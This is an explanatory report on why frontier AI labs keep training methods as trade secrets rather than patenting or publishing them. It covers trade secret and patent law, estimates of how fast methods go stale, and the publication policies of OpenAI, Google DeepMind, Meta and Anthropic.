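# Why frontier AI labs keep core methods as trade secrets, and the effects on safety

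## What frontier labs hold back, and the law of patents and trade secrets

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that develop AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A lab can patent an invention, publish it without a patent, or keep it secret. A patent gives the lab a time-limited right to stop others from using the invention, but the lab must describe it publicly. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. AI companies used to publish a good deal of their research. In 2017, for example, Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in an open paper. Labs now keep most of what matters commercially as trade secrets.

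The choice also affects safety. Regulators and academics cannot check a method they have never seen, and a technique for making models behave well does less good if only one company knows it. But a reckless developer or a hostile government will find it harder to copy an unpublished method.

### What a lab could reveal

A lab that has just finished training a model holds at least eight kinds of information about it:

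- Architecture: the layout of the network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect.
- Model weights: the numbers the model learns in training, which are enough to run it.
- Training data: the text, images and other material the model learned from, whether the lab collected it from the web, licensed it, paid people to write it or generated it with another model.
- Training methods: the data choices, algorithms, settings and order of steps that produce the model.
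- Failed experiments: the approaches the lab tried and dropped, which a rival might otherwise pay to try again.
- Compute used: the amount of calculation that went into training, which gives a rough idea of the cost.
- Safety methods: the techniques for making the model behave as intended, resisting misuse, and testing and monitoring the model.
- Test results: the model's scores on tests of ability and risk, including tests the lab ran before release.

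*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest count of what AI companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 pieces of information they could reveal, and the average score was just under 41. Companies revealed least about their training data, their compute, and how people use the finished models and the effects of that use. A middle group of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can sell AI models and still disclose nearly all of this information, though IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

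A lab can release one item on the list and still withhold the others. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let outsiders download the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues scored, yet the three companies averaged only 30.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two scores are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues rewrote the test in between. Of the 100 items, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and some had become stricter. In 2024 the companies all submitted their own reports, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13, including Anthropic. Part of the fall does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave a figure for its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

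The labs do not really dispute the general picture. "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs," Anthropic wrote when it introduced *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed new figures for labs to share.

### What counts as a trade secret

The main federal trade secret law in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Under section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, information must meet two tests to count as a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

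Neither test is very demanding. To meet the value test, information need only give a more than trivial advantage, according to a standard reference work that the legal scholar Sprankling cites in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. Potential value counts, so an idea that nobody has yet tried at scale can qualify.

In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), the law professor Camilla Hrdy explains that when courts decide whether a company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, they defer a good deal to technical barriers such as passwords, and to terms of use that restrict what customers may do. Courts are less likely to help a company that leaves the information in plain view. If a user can get a chatbot to print its hidden instructions with a simple request, the company will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care to protect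 them.

Companies in Europe rely on the Trade Secrets Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It lists three conditions for a trade secret where the American statute lists two, but only because it treats secrecy and the value of that secrecy separately. Under the directive, information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a training method built entirely from published techniques can still be a trade secret if outsiders do not know the combination. The directive excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work from an employer's trade secrets.

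Trade secret protection requires no application or registration, so it is immediate and cheap. But as Sidney Wright notes on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s site, this also means no registry exists to prove who had the secret first.

### What rivals may still do

Trade secret law prohibits certain ways of getting and using information, but it does not give the owner a monopoly on the information itself. Under the U.S. Code, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft, bribery, espionage or a breach of a duty of confidence, or by using or disclosing it while knowing that it was obtained that way. The statute expressly excludes independent derivation (working the idea out for oneself) and reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made) from improper means.

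If a rival lab's researchers independently discover the same training method, they owe the first lab nothing. Sprankling describes such a rival as functionally a co-owner of the secret. The European Union's directive also allows both independent discovery and reverse engineering, though a contract can forbid reverse engineering.

That qualification matters a lot for AI. Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send questions to the lab's servers and can study only the answers, and they have to accept the lab's terms first. Rutgers Law notes in a summary of Hrdy's research that OpenAI's terms limit users' ability to reverse engineer its models.

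The litigator Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, calls it an open question whether breaking those terms turns lawful study into misappropriation. The nearest precedent she offers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a 2020 case in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Each quote was public, but the appeals court held that taking them on a scale no human could manage might still count as improper means. A lab could build a case on that ruling, but the comparison is imperfect because a rival can copy a database of quotes outright but can only approximate a language model's abilities by training on its answers.

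A trade secret can lose its protection without becoming public. Under a rule from the 1984 Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, telling a secret to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential extinguishes the right. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) covers a court that applied this rule in deciding against a woman who claimed trade secrets in "protocols and frameworks" she had developed using ChatGPT. The court found that she had voluntarily shared them with OpenAI and had alleged no reasonable measures to protect them. A lab that wants to show its methods to an outside researcher therefore needs a confidentiality agreement first.

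A lab can still sue whoever leaked its trade secret, so Wright slightly overstates the problem in writing that trade secrets offer "no recourse" once the information becomes public. The U.S. Code allows damages for the loss, plus up to twice that amount if the leaker acted willfully and maliciously. But the lab cannot make the information secret again or stop competitors from using what has become common knowledge.

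### Patents and defensive publication

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. In return, the government lets the inventor exclude everyone else from using it for a limited time. In the United States, the term ends 20 years after the filing date, according to the statute reproduced in the USPTO's *Patent Term*. The patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing, even if it has not yet decided whether to grant the patent.

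A patent gives its owner much more power than a trade secret does, because the owner can enforce it even against a rival who invented the same thing independently. But a patent is also much harder to get, since the invention has to be new, useful, non-obvious and of a kind that patent law covers. The last requirement is often an obstacle for AI methods. Even with a patent, an owner may have trouble detecting that a rival is using the method.

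Defensive publication means publicly describing an invention so that nobody else can patent it afterward. It works because a patent requires an invention to be new, and a published invention no longer is. A company that does this gives up any chance of excluding others from using the invention, in return for assurance that it will not be excluded itself. An ordinary research paper has the same legal effect, whatever its purpose.

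### One training trick by three routes

Suppose a lab discovers that feeding a model its training data in a particular order cuts the compute it needs by a tenth. The trick is invented, but the legal consequences are roughly these:

| Route | After one month | After two years | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent | The lab and the patent office know. Anyone who finds the trick independently may use it for now. | Anyone can read the application. Others may use the trick, but may owe royalties later if the office grants the patent. | Everyone knows. With a patent in force, others need the lab's permission. If the office refused, everyone may use it. |
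| Defensive publication | Everyone knows and everyone may use it. | No change. | No change. |
| Trade secret | A few employees know. The lab may use it, and so may anyone who finds it independently. | Perhaps a rival or two has found it independently and may use it. Anyone who knowingly got it from a thief may not. | If it is still secret, the position is the same. If it has become public, everyone may use it. |

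At the two-year mark, the whole field has been able to read about the trick for six months, and the lab may not yet have a patent to enforce. The law offers a partial remedy. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the patent statute, *Title 35*, the patent owner can eventually collect a reasonable royalty for use between publication and grant, but only from someone who had actual notice of the published application. If the patent office rejects the application, the lab has disclosed the trick to its competitors without getting a patent. A lab that files only in the United States can avoid this by asking the office not to publish before the grant, but it then gives up on patents elsewhere.

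A lab that keeps a method secret risks a rival discovering it independently. Besides using the method, the rival could publish it, which would end the secret for everyone, or try to patent it. American law gives some protection to a company that had already been using the method commercially for at least a year before the rival filed, but a lab worried about a rival's patent may prefer to publish first.

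The ten-year column may be mostly academic, since few training tricks stay valuable for that long in a field that moves this fast.

### How far the definition reaches

Trade secret law covers much more than training techniques. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, by the legal scholar Hattingh (2025), points out that almost any information can qualify if the company treats it as secret and a competitor would gain from having it. Its examples include compute, research ideas, business strategies, knowledge of what does not work, and the fact that a lab is pursuing or has achieved a particular capability.

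On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan wrote that labs rarely share this kind of data. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the charts included three internal models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above the strongest one it had released.

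Before that day, the existence and strength of the November model could plausibly have met both legal tests, provided that Anthropic had kept them confidential. A competitor would have wanted this information when deciding when to launch its own model or how much to spend on the next one. Once the chart was public, the information could no longer be a trade secret. Kaplan deliberately released the data in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had proposed that labs use such measures to set common limits on how far they push ahead before they can understand and monitor their models.

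A month earlier, Anthropic had instead removed most of the evidence that METR, the independent evaluator, found most informative from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is close to the statute's test of economic value, though nobody has had to prove in court that the passages were trade secrets. As Hattingh observes, a company often learns whether information qualifies only when someone litigates, and until then it has a strong incentive to assume that it does.

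## Why secrecy usually beats a patent for training methods

A lab choosing between a patent and secrecy can settle most cases with four tests:

- Detection: could the lab tell from outside that a rival was using the invention?
- Timing: will the invention still matter when the patent office grants the patent?
- Eligibility: is it the kind of thing that patent law covers?
- Reverse engineering: could rivals work it out from the product?

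Detection, timing and reverse engineering usually favor keeping a training method secret over patenting it. Patent eligibility used to favor secrecy too, but the US Patent Office has become more receptive to patents on training methods since late 2025. These factors concern only competition, and labs also withhold some methods for safety reasons.

### What outsiders can see

If the lab patented the data-ordering trick, it would have difficulty telling whether a rival had copied it. The rival would train its model in its own data center and sell only the model's answers, which would look much the same whether the rival had used the trick or just bought more compute. A court could order the rival to hand over its training records, but the lab would have to sue first, and American courts expect a plaintiff to have some factual basis for an accusation before making it.

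When labs published more, a rival's paper could provide the basis for an infringement claim. A lab that stops publishing is harder to catch infringing, so other labs have less reason to patent their training methods.

A US patent on a training method covers only training in the United States, so a lab may be unable to enforce its patent against a rival that trained abroad, even if it knows what the rival did. Congress partly addressed this by making it an infringement to import a product made overseas with a patented process. But in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, held that this rule covers physical goods and not information. Model weights are numbers, so a rival that trained overseas would have a decent argument that the rule does not cover its weights.

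If it is hard to detect that a lab has used a training method, the method is nearly always hard to reverse engineer too, so a patent on it is hard to enforce and a secret is easy to keep. Someone who studies a closed model's answers may guess the general approach, but will not learn the mix of data, the settings or the order of the steps. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can copy some of the abilities without revealing the method that produced them. A secret can still leak in other ways, especially when staff change employers.

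### How quickly a method goes stale

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Its central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given point on that scale falls sixfold each year.

The patent office publishes an application 18 months after it is filed. At a sixfold annual gain in compute efficiency, rivals by then need only about a fifteenth (1/6^1.5) of the compute to match what the lab's model could do on the day it filed. American applications commonly take a little over two years to be granted, and after two years rivals need only a thirty-sixth of the compute.

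At the same rate, a method that halves the compute is worth just under five months of the whole field's progress, and the data-ordering trick, which saves a tenth, is worth about three weeks. If a method stays useful for 18 months after filing, its value is gone before the lab has a patent to enforce. Wright makes the more general point that the patent process often outlasts the commercial life of the technology.

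The sum depends heavily on the growth rate, which nobody knows well. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger computers, Ho and colleagues needed to know how much capability extra compute adds on its own. They had enough data to estimate this for only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the results implied annual gains ranging from none to fiftyfold. They got a central figure of ninefold when they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models. An older paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found much slower progress, with the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halving every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

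| Estimate | Efficiency gain in one year | In 18 months | In two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | None | None | None |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 times | 15 times | 36 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 9 times | 27 times | 81 times |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50 times | About 350 times | 2,500 times |

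At the rate of algorithmic progress Hernandez and Brown measured, a method that halves the compute needed to train a model to a given performance is equivalent to 16 months of progress. This somewhat strengthens the case for patenting such a method.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats a method as worthless once the field has moved on, when many methods still help. A trick that saves a tenth of the compute today may keep saving a tenth on top of every later improvement, and labs still use the transformer nine years after Google published it. The fifteenfold figure measures how much the field changes in 18 months, which is only a rough guide to how fast any one method loses its value. The timing argument is strong for small tricks that the next model generation will replace, but weak for foundational ideas. A lab often cannot tell which kind it has when it must decide whether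 to file a patent.

A lab that files only in the United States can ask the patent office not to publish its application. If the application is failing, the lab can then abandon it and keep the method secret. In exchange, the lab gives up foreign patents and provisional rights, which let a patent holder collect a royalty for use of the invention between publication and grant. Provisional rights are weak anyway, because the claims in the granted patent must be substantially identical to the published ones, and applicants often narrow their claims during examination. To collect the royalty, a lab must also have notified the rival using its method, which it can hardly do if it cannot detect that use.

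A lab can also pay the US Patent Office for prioritized examination, which aims to reach a final decision within about a year. On the central estimate, the field will have advanced sixfold by then.

Contested applications can take far longer. In January 2019, DeepMind filed a US patent application on elastic weight consolidation, a method for training one model on several tasks in turn. According to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), the examiner issued a final rejection in December 2022, and the Board, which hears appeals within the Patent Office, upheld it in March 2025. DeepMind still had no patent that September, 80 months after filing. Even at Hernandez and Brown's slower rate, efficiency would improve 32-fold in that time. DeepMind could not have kept the method secret instead of filing, because its researchers had already described it in a 2016 paper.

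### Whether patent law covers a training method

American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and they count mathematics as abstract. In the leading case, *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer as the middleman in financial transactions. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* describes the two-step *Alice* test. A court first asks whether the patent is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the court looks for an "inventive concept" that makes the idea eligible for a patent, and running the idea on an ordinary computer does not count as one. A training method is a series of mathematical operations on a computer, so *Alice* put such patents in doubt.

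The Federal Circuit first applied the test to machine learning patents in *Recentive v. Fox*, in April 2025. Recentive Analytics had sued Fox over four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and choose which programs a broadcaster shows in each region. According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025), Recentive conceded that its patents did not claim a specific way of improving the algorithm. The court found them ineligible, even though the software was faster than people at the same job. The court limited its ruling to patents that apply generic machine learning to a new kind of data without disclosing any improvement to the models. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025.

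DeepMind's application, by contrast, described an improvement to machine learning itself. When a network learns a second task, it tends to lose its skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method estimates how important each parameter is to the first task, then penalizes changes to the important ones while the model learns the second. The Board had nevertheless added its own eligibility rejection in March 2025 to the examiner's finding that the method was obvious.

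That September a review panel overturned the eligibility rejection, in a decision by the Patent Office's new director, John Squires. Crouch (2025), in *Director Squires Takes Aim § 101 Rejections*, reports that Squires had been in office for a week and used the decision to warn against excluding AI inventions from the patent system altogether. The panel agreed that the claims included mathematics but found that they improved how the model operates, because it could learn new tasks while keeping its old skills and using less storage.

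In November 2025 the office made the decision binding on its examiners and judges. The following month Charles Kim, the deputy commissioner for patents, added it to the examiners' manual. In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, Kim (2025) also told examiners that an application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognize the improvement, and that a bare assertion that something works better is not enough. The claim itself must include the steps that produce the improvement. A lab seeking a patent would therefore have to disclose the steps it would most like to hide.

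DeepMind won on eligibility, but the USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025) notes that the obviousness rejection still stood, so the win did not secure the patent. The notice presents such rejections as the proper way to keep patents from being too broad.

Other applicants have won more often since Squires arrived, though most still lose. Crouch (2026), in *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires*, found that the Board reversed between 8% and 12% of the eligibility rejections it reviewed for most of 2024 and early 2025. The rate rose to 18% in October 2025 and 29% in November. Borella and DeGroft (2026), whose count, like Crouch's, is not limited to AI, found that the Board upheld 88.3% of such rejections in the first three quarters of 2025 and 75.4% in the fourth.

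The Patent Office's view of eligibility does not bind the courts, and they have not followed it. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit extended *Recentive* in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, a dispute over software that uses a patient's photographs to judge how well an orthodontic aligner fits. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labeled dental images, which the court treated as a conventional part of machine learning. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* stresses that the ruling is nonprecedential, so it does not bind future panels, and that the court did not call machine learning patents ineligible as a class. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court denied two more petitions about computer-related inventions (Brachmann 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*), and it has shown no sign of wanting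 to clarify eligibility.

A company has a reasonable case under both *Recentive* and *Desjardins* for patenting a method that makes training cheaper or better. Wright says current law mostly does not let companies patent training data, model architecture, tuning methods or knowledge of failed approaches. That is about right for data and failed approaches, but too broad for architectures and tuning methods.

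Obviousness may be the bigger obstacle to patenting much of what labs know. Patent law generally treats finding the best value for a known setting as routine work, so a lab may spend a fortune working out which learning rate and data mix to use and still have nothing it can patent. Trade secret law does not require information to be non-obvious.

Secrecy also has an advantage when a lab's own AI models come up with the method. Sprankling explains that an invention made by AI without a significant human contribution cannot be patented and enters the public domain unless it qualifies as a trade secret. The Patent Office has reworded its guidance since Sprankling wrote, but it still requires a human inventor.

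### Where patents still win

The four tests give different answers for other kinds of invention.

| Invention | Detection | Timing | Eligibility | Reverse engineering | Usual best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training method | Hard | Often stale by the grant | Plausible if it improves training itself | Hard | Secrecy |
| Architecture | Easy if the rival releases its weights, otherwise hard | A basic design can last many years | Plausible if it improves the model itself | Easy if the lab releases its weights, otherwise hard | Secrecy for a closed model, a patent for a basic design the lab means to publish |
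| Chip design | Feasible for a chip on sale | Usually still useful | Rarely a problem | Feasible for a chip on sale | Patent |
| User-facing feature | Easy | Varies | Doubtful if an ordinary model does a new job | Easy from the day of launch | Patent if the feature is eligible |

Chips are the clearest case for patents, because trade secret law allows a competitor to buy one, open it and photograph its layers. The patent owner can inspect a competitor's chip the same way to look for infringement. Chips take years to design and stay in use for years, so a patent granted after two or three years is still useful. A lab that uses its chips only in its own data centers can hide more of the design, though its manufacturer still has to know it.

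Launching a user-facing feature, such as a new way to edit a document with a chatbot, gives the idea away. Secrecy can still protect the code behind it, but only a patent could stop rivals from offering the same feature. Many features simply apply an existing model to a new task, so under *Recentive* patents on them can be hard to defend in court, even when they are easy to enforce in practice. OpenAI's early patents nevertheless include one on using a language model to insert text into a document and one on connecting a language model to outside services.

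Architectures fall in between, and Google's handling of the transformer shows that a company can publish and patent the same invention. Google filed a provisional application in May 2017, a few weeks before its researchers released the paper. Filing first mattered because many patent offices outside the United States would have counted the paper against a later application. The US Patent Office granted the patent, titled "Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks", in October 2019. By then OpenAI had built GPT-2 on the transformer. The patent came too late to stop competitors from starting to use the design, but the design was still far from obsolete, so the transformer is the best counterexample to the timing argument.

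### The case for patents

The strongest reason for a lab to patent a training method is that a rival may well discover it independently. A patent would still protect the lab in that case, but trade secret law would not. Sprankling notes that patent infringement is a strict liability offense, so the owner need not show that the rival copied anything or knew about the patent.

This risk is probably high among frontier labs. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the whole group was within roughly four and a half months. This suggests that few secrets were giving any lab a long lead. It doesn't prove that the labs were finding the same methods, since some may have relied on more compute or on leaked ideas. Short leads also make patents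 less useful, because a lead of a few months ends well before a patent is granted.

Licensing is also easier with a patent, because the owner can show the method to anyone and still charge for its use. A company that wants to buy a secret needs to know what it is before agreeing on a price, and once it knows, it has less reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Confidentiality agreements help, but many buyers are reluctant to sign one before they know whether their own researchers already have the same idea.

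A patent owner can also sue without worrying that the case will destroy the asset. Wright warns that in a trade secret lawsuit, the exchange of evidence may expose the information the company is trying to protect. Judges can reduce this risk by sealing documents and restricting who sees them.

The public benefits too, because academics and rival labs can study a patented method. For training methods, the benefit depends on how quickly they become outdated. If the sixfold estimate is even roughly right, most of what is in an 18-month-old application will be more useful to researchers studying how existing models work than to labs building competitive new ones.

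Finally, a company can hold patents mainly to discourage lawsuits. If a competitor sues it for infringement, it can use its own patents to sue back. This does not work against firms that buy patents only to sue over them, because they make no products that could infringe.

OpenAI says it intends to use its own patents this way. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) argued that the company's reputation for relying on trade secrets was years out of date. Eleven OpenAI patents and applications had become public that year, and the company was seeking unusually fast grants, which IPKat took as a sign that it meant to enforce them. Eleven is still a small number for a company of its size, and the 18-month publication delay means any count of published filings lags behind what a lab is doing.

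That October, OpenAI promised to use its patents only defensively. The pledge, in OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), is one sentence long and consists mostly of exceptions. It does not protect anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or does things "that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) criticized the breadth of these exceptions. The last one arguably covers a rival that takes OpenAI's customers, since losing customers harms OpenAI.

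The pledge also has no stated duration. The legal article *OpenAI's patent pledge* compares it with Moderna's 2020 pledge not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic. Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech two years later. The article concludes that OpenAI's vague conditions and missing dates make its pledge difficult for others to rely on. A startup building on a method that OpenAI has patented would be wise to ask for a license.

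## How labs decide what to publish, delay or withhold

OpenAI's patent pledge is much narrower than the promise it made when it introduced itself as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015. It said then that it would share any patents with the world and strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code (OpenAI, 2015). By 2023 it would not reveal the size of its main model. Google, whose published research OpenAI had built on, became more guarded the same year. Several Chinese labs, by contrast, publish more about how they train their best models than the leading American labs do.

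### OpenAI's path from openness to secrecy

OpenAI's founders expected to become less open almost from the start. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI was announced, research director Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on the dangers of open-sourcing AI. According to the article, safe AI may be harder to build than unsafe AI, in which case publishing everything would help an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. In the email, to which Musk replied "Yup", Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

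OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it chose which emails the public saw. It also cut Sutskever's sentence short in the main text of its post. UPI (2024) quotes the rest, in which he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". A new lab with no products could offer researchers the freedom to publish, which many of them valued.

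In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected to publish less in the future. The only reason it gave in public was "safety and security concerns".

OpenAI acted on that expectation ten months later with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the weights, the dataset and the training code because people might use the model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. But it published a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of the size. It also described how it had built the dataset, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could use this information to rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many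 groups could do so at first and give everyone else time to prepare.

Larger versions followed in May, August and November 2019, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model. Critics had doubted the danger from the beginning. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academics, some of whom charged that OpenAI only wanted media attention. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry "misplaced" in retrospect but credited it with leading to OpenAI's strategy of releasing models gradually.

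When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it still published the number of parameters and the mix of training data. It withheld the weights and sold access to the model through its own servers.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data, then adjusted using human feedback on its answers. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the compute, how the dataset was built and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

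The report did contain one substantial technical result. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the part of the loss that extra compute cannot remove. But OpenAI did not publish the fitted values, and its chart gave each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the method worked but not how much compute OpenAI had used.

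Sutskever said in a *Fortune* interview with Kahn (2023) that competition was a bigger reason for OpenAI's secrecy than safety. He also told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more dangerous. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, he answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." That answer is hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, in which he treated openness as a useful temporary strategy.

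### How Google DeepMind reviews a paper

Google tightened its rules at about the same time. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff about a new policy, which the Washington Post reported in May. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, researchers could now publish only after Google had a chance to build their findings into its products, partly because of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. That April, Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind.

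On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that the merged lab had become stricter still. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind has not published its rules. Other outlets' accounts of the Financial Times story suggest roughly this process, though the order is partly a guess:

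1. The researcher finds out early on whether the work is likely to be publishable.
2. The researcher persuades several colleagues that the paper is worth publishing. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes this as a requirement for multiple approvals.
3. Reviewers consider whether the paper would help competitors, or make Google's Gemini models look weak beside them.
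4. If the paper concerns generative AI and counts as "strategic", DeepMind may hold it back for six months.
5. DeepMind releases the paper or blocks it altogether.

A paper on the data-ordering trick would probably be hard to get past the third step, because any rival could use the trick. If DeepMind released the paper after six months, most of the commercial advantage might already be gone, because six months is longer than the gap Ho and colleagues found between the leading models.

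*Shifting Tides*, Joshua Berkowitz's blog post on the Financial Times story, describes allegations that DeepMind blocked one paper that compared Gemini unfavorably with GPT-4 and another that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. Neither case involved a method that rivals could copy. DeepMind may have blocked the ChatGPT paper to avoid looking combative. It replied that when it finds security flaws, it gives the affected company time to fix them before publishing.

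DeepMind also defended the wider policy, saying that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that telling researchers early what they can publish saves them wasted effort. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company acknowledged the policy had changed. The number of papers doesn't really address the complaint, because DeepMind could publish hundreds a year and still withhold the few that matter most to competitors. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

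Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules would also make it harder to release something like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The embargo reportedly targets generative AI, so it may not cover much of DeepMind's biology research. But her concern is reasonable, because DeepMind had already become more guarded about biology too. It published a paper on AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code, which it released to academics that November after scientists protested.

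### Publication policies in late 2026

None of the four largest American labs appears to have published detailed rules for deciding which papers to hold back. Outsiders have to rely on broad statements of principle, leaks and what the labs release.

Anthropic has the clearest stated rule. In its *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, it said it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. Staff say it decides case by case whether to publish safety research, and leans toward publishing. Kaplan's release of the company's loss curves in December 2026 is a partial exception to its capabilities rule, since the curves show how fast the models are improving but not how Anthropic improved them.

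OpenAI's Charter, which warned that safety concerns would reduce publishing, was still on the company's website in June 2026. In his newer statement of principles, Altman promises transparency about changes to how OpenAI operates but does not mention publishing research. The company discloses more about some models than others. In August 2025 it released the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss, and disclosed their architecture and how many hours of chip time the larger one took to train, but it did not release the training data.

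Google DeepMind's 2025 rules are the latest that outsiders know in any detail. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) still described them as a possible reason for researchers leaving. Google also releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* notes that Gemma 4 comes from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, but the weights alone do not reveal that research.

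Meta, once the most open of the four, has also added checks. In fall 2025 The Information reported that Meta's research lab, FAIR, had to put its papers through an additional review before publication. Meta also wanted the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time on outside publication, which could help competitors. The change upset the lab's co-founder, Yann LeCun, so much that he talked about resigning as chief scientist, and he left Meta around the end of the year. heise online's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson as replying that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". That statement is compatible with the report, which described an extra review rather than a ban.

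### Telling the motives apart

A lab might withhold research to protect its lead, prevent misuse, avoid lawsuits over its training data or protect its reputation, or because nobody had time to write it up. These motives often lead to the same decision, but they differ in what else they predict:

| Motive | What the lab would hold back | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive lead | Methods that rivals could copy | The lab publishes once the method is in its products or rivals have caught up |
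| Misuse | Weights and details that would help an attacker | The lab stays silent even when publishing would help its business, but shows the details to vetted outsiders |
| Legal exposure | Where the training data came from | The lab describes data it has licensed but not the rest, even for retired models |
| Reputation | Findings that embarrass the lab | The lab blocks unflattering papers that contain no method worth copying |
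| Effort | Small results and engineering work | Staff explain the work readily when asked, and publish more when a short note will do |

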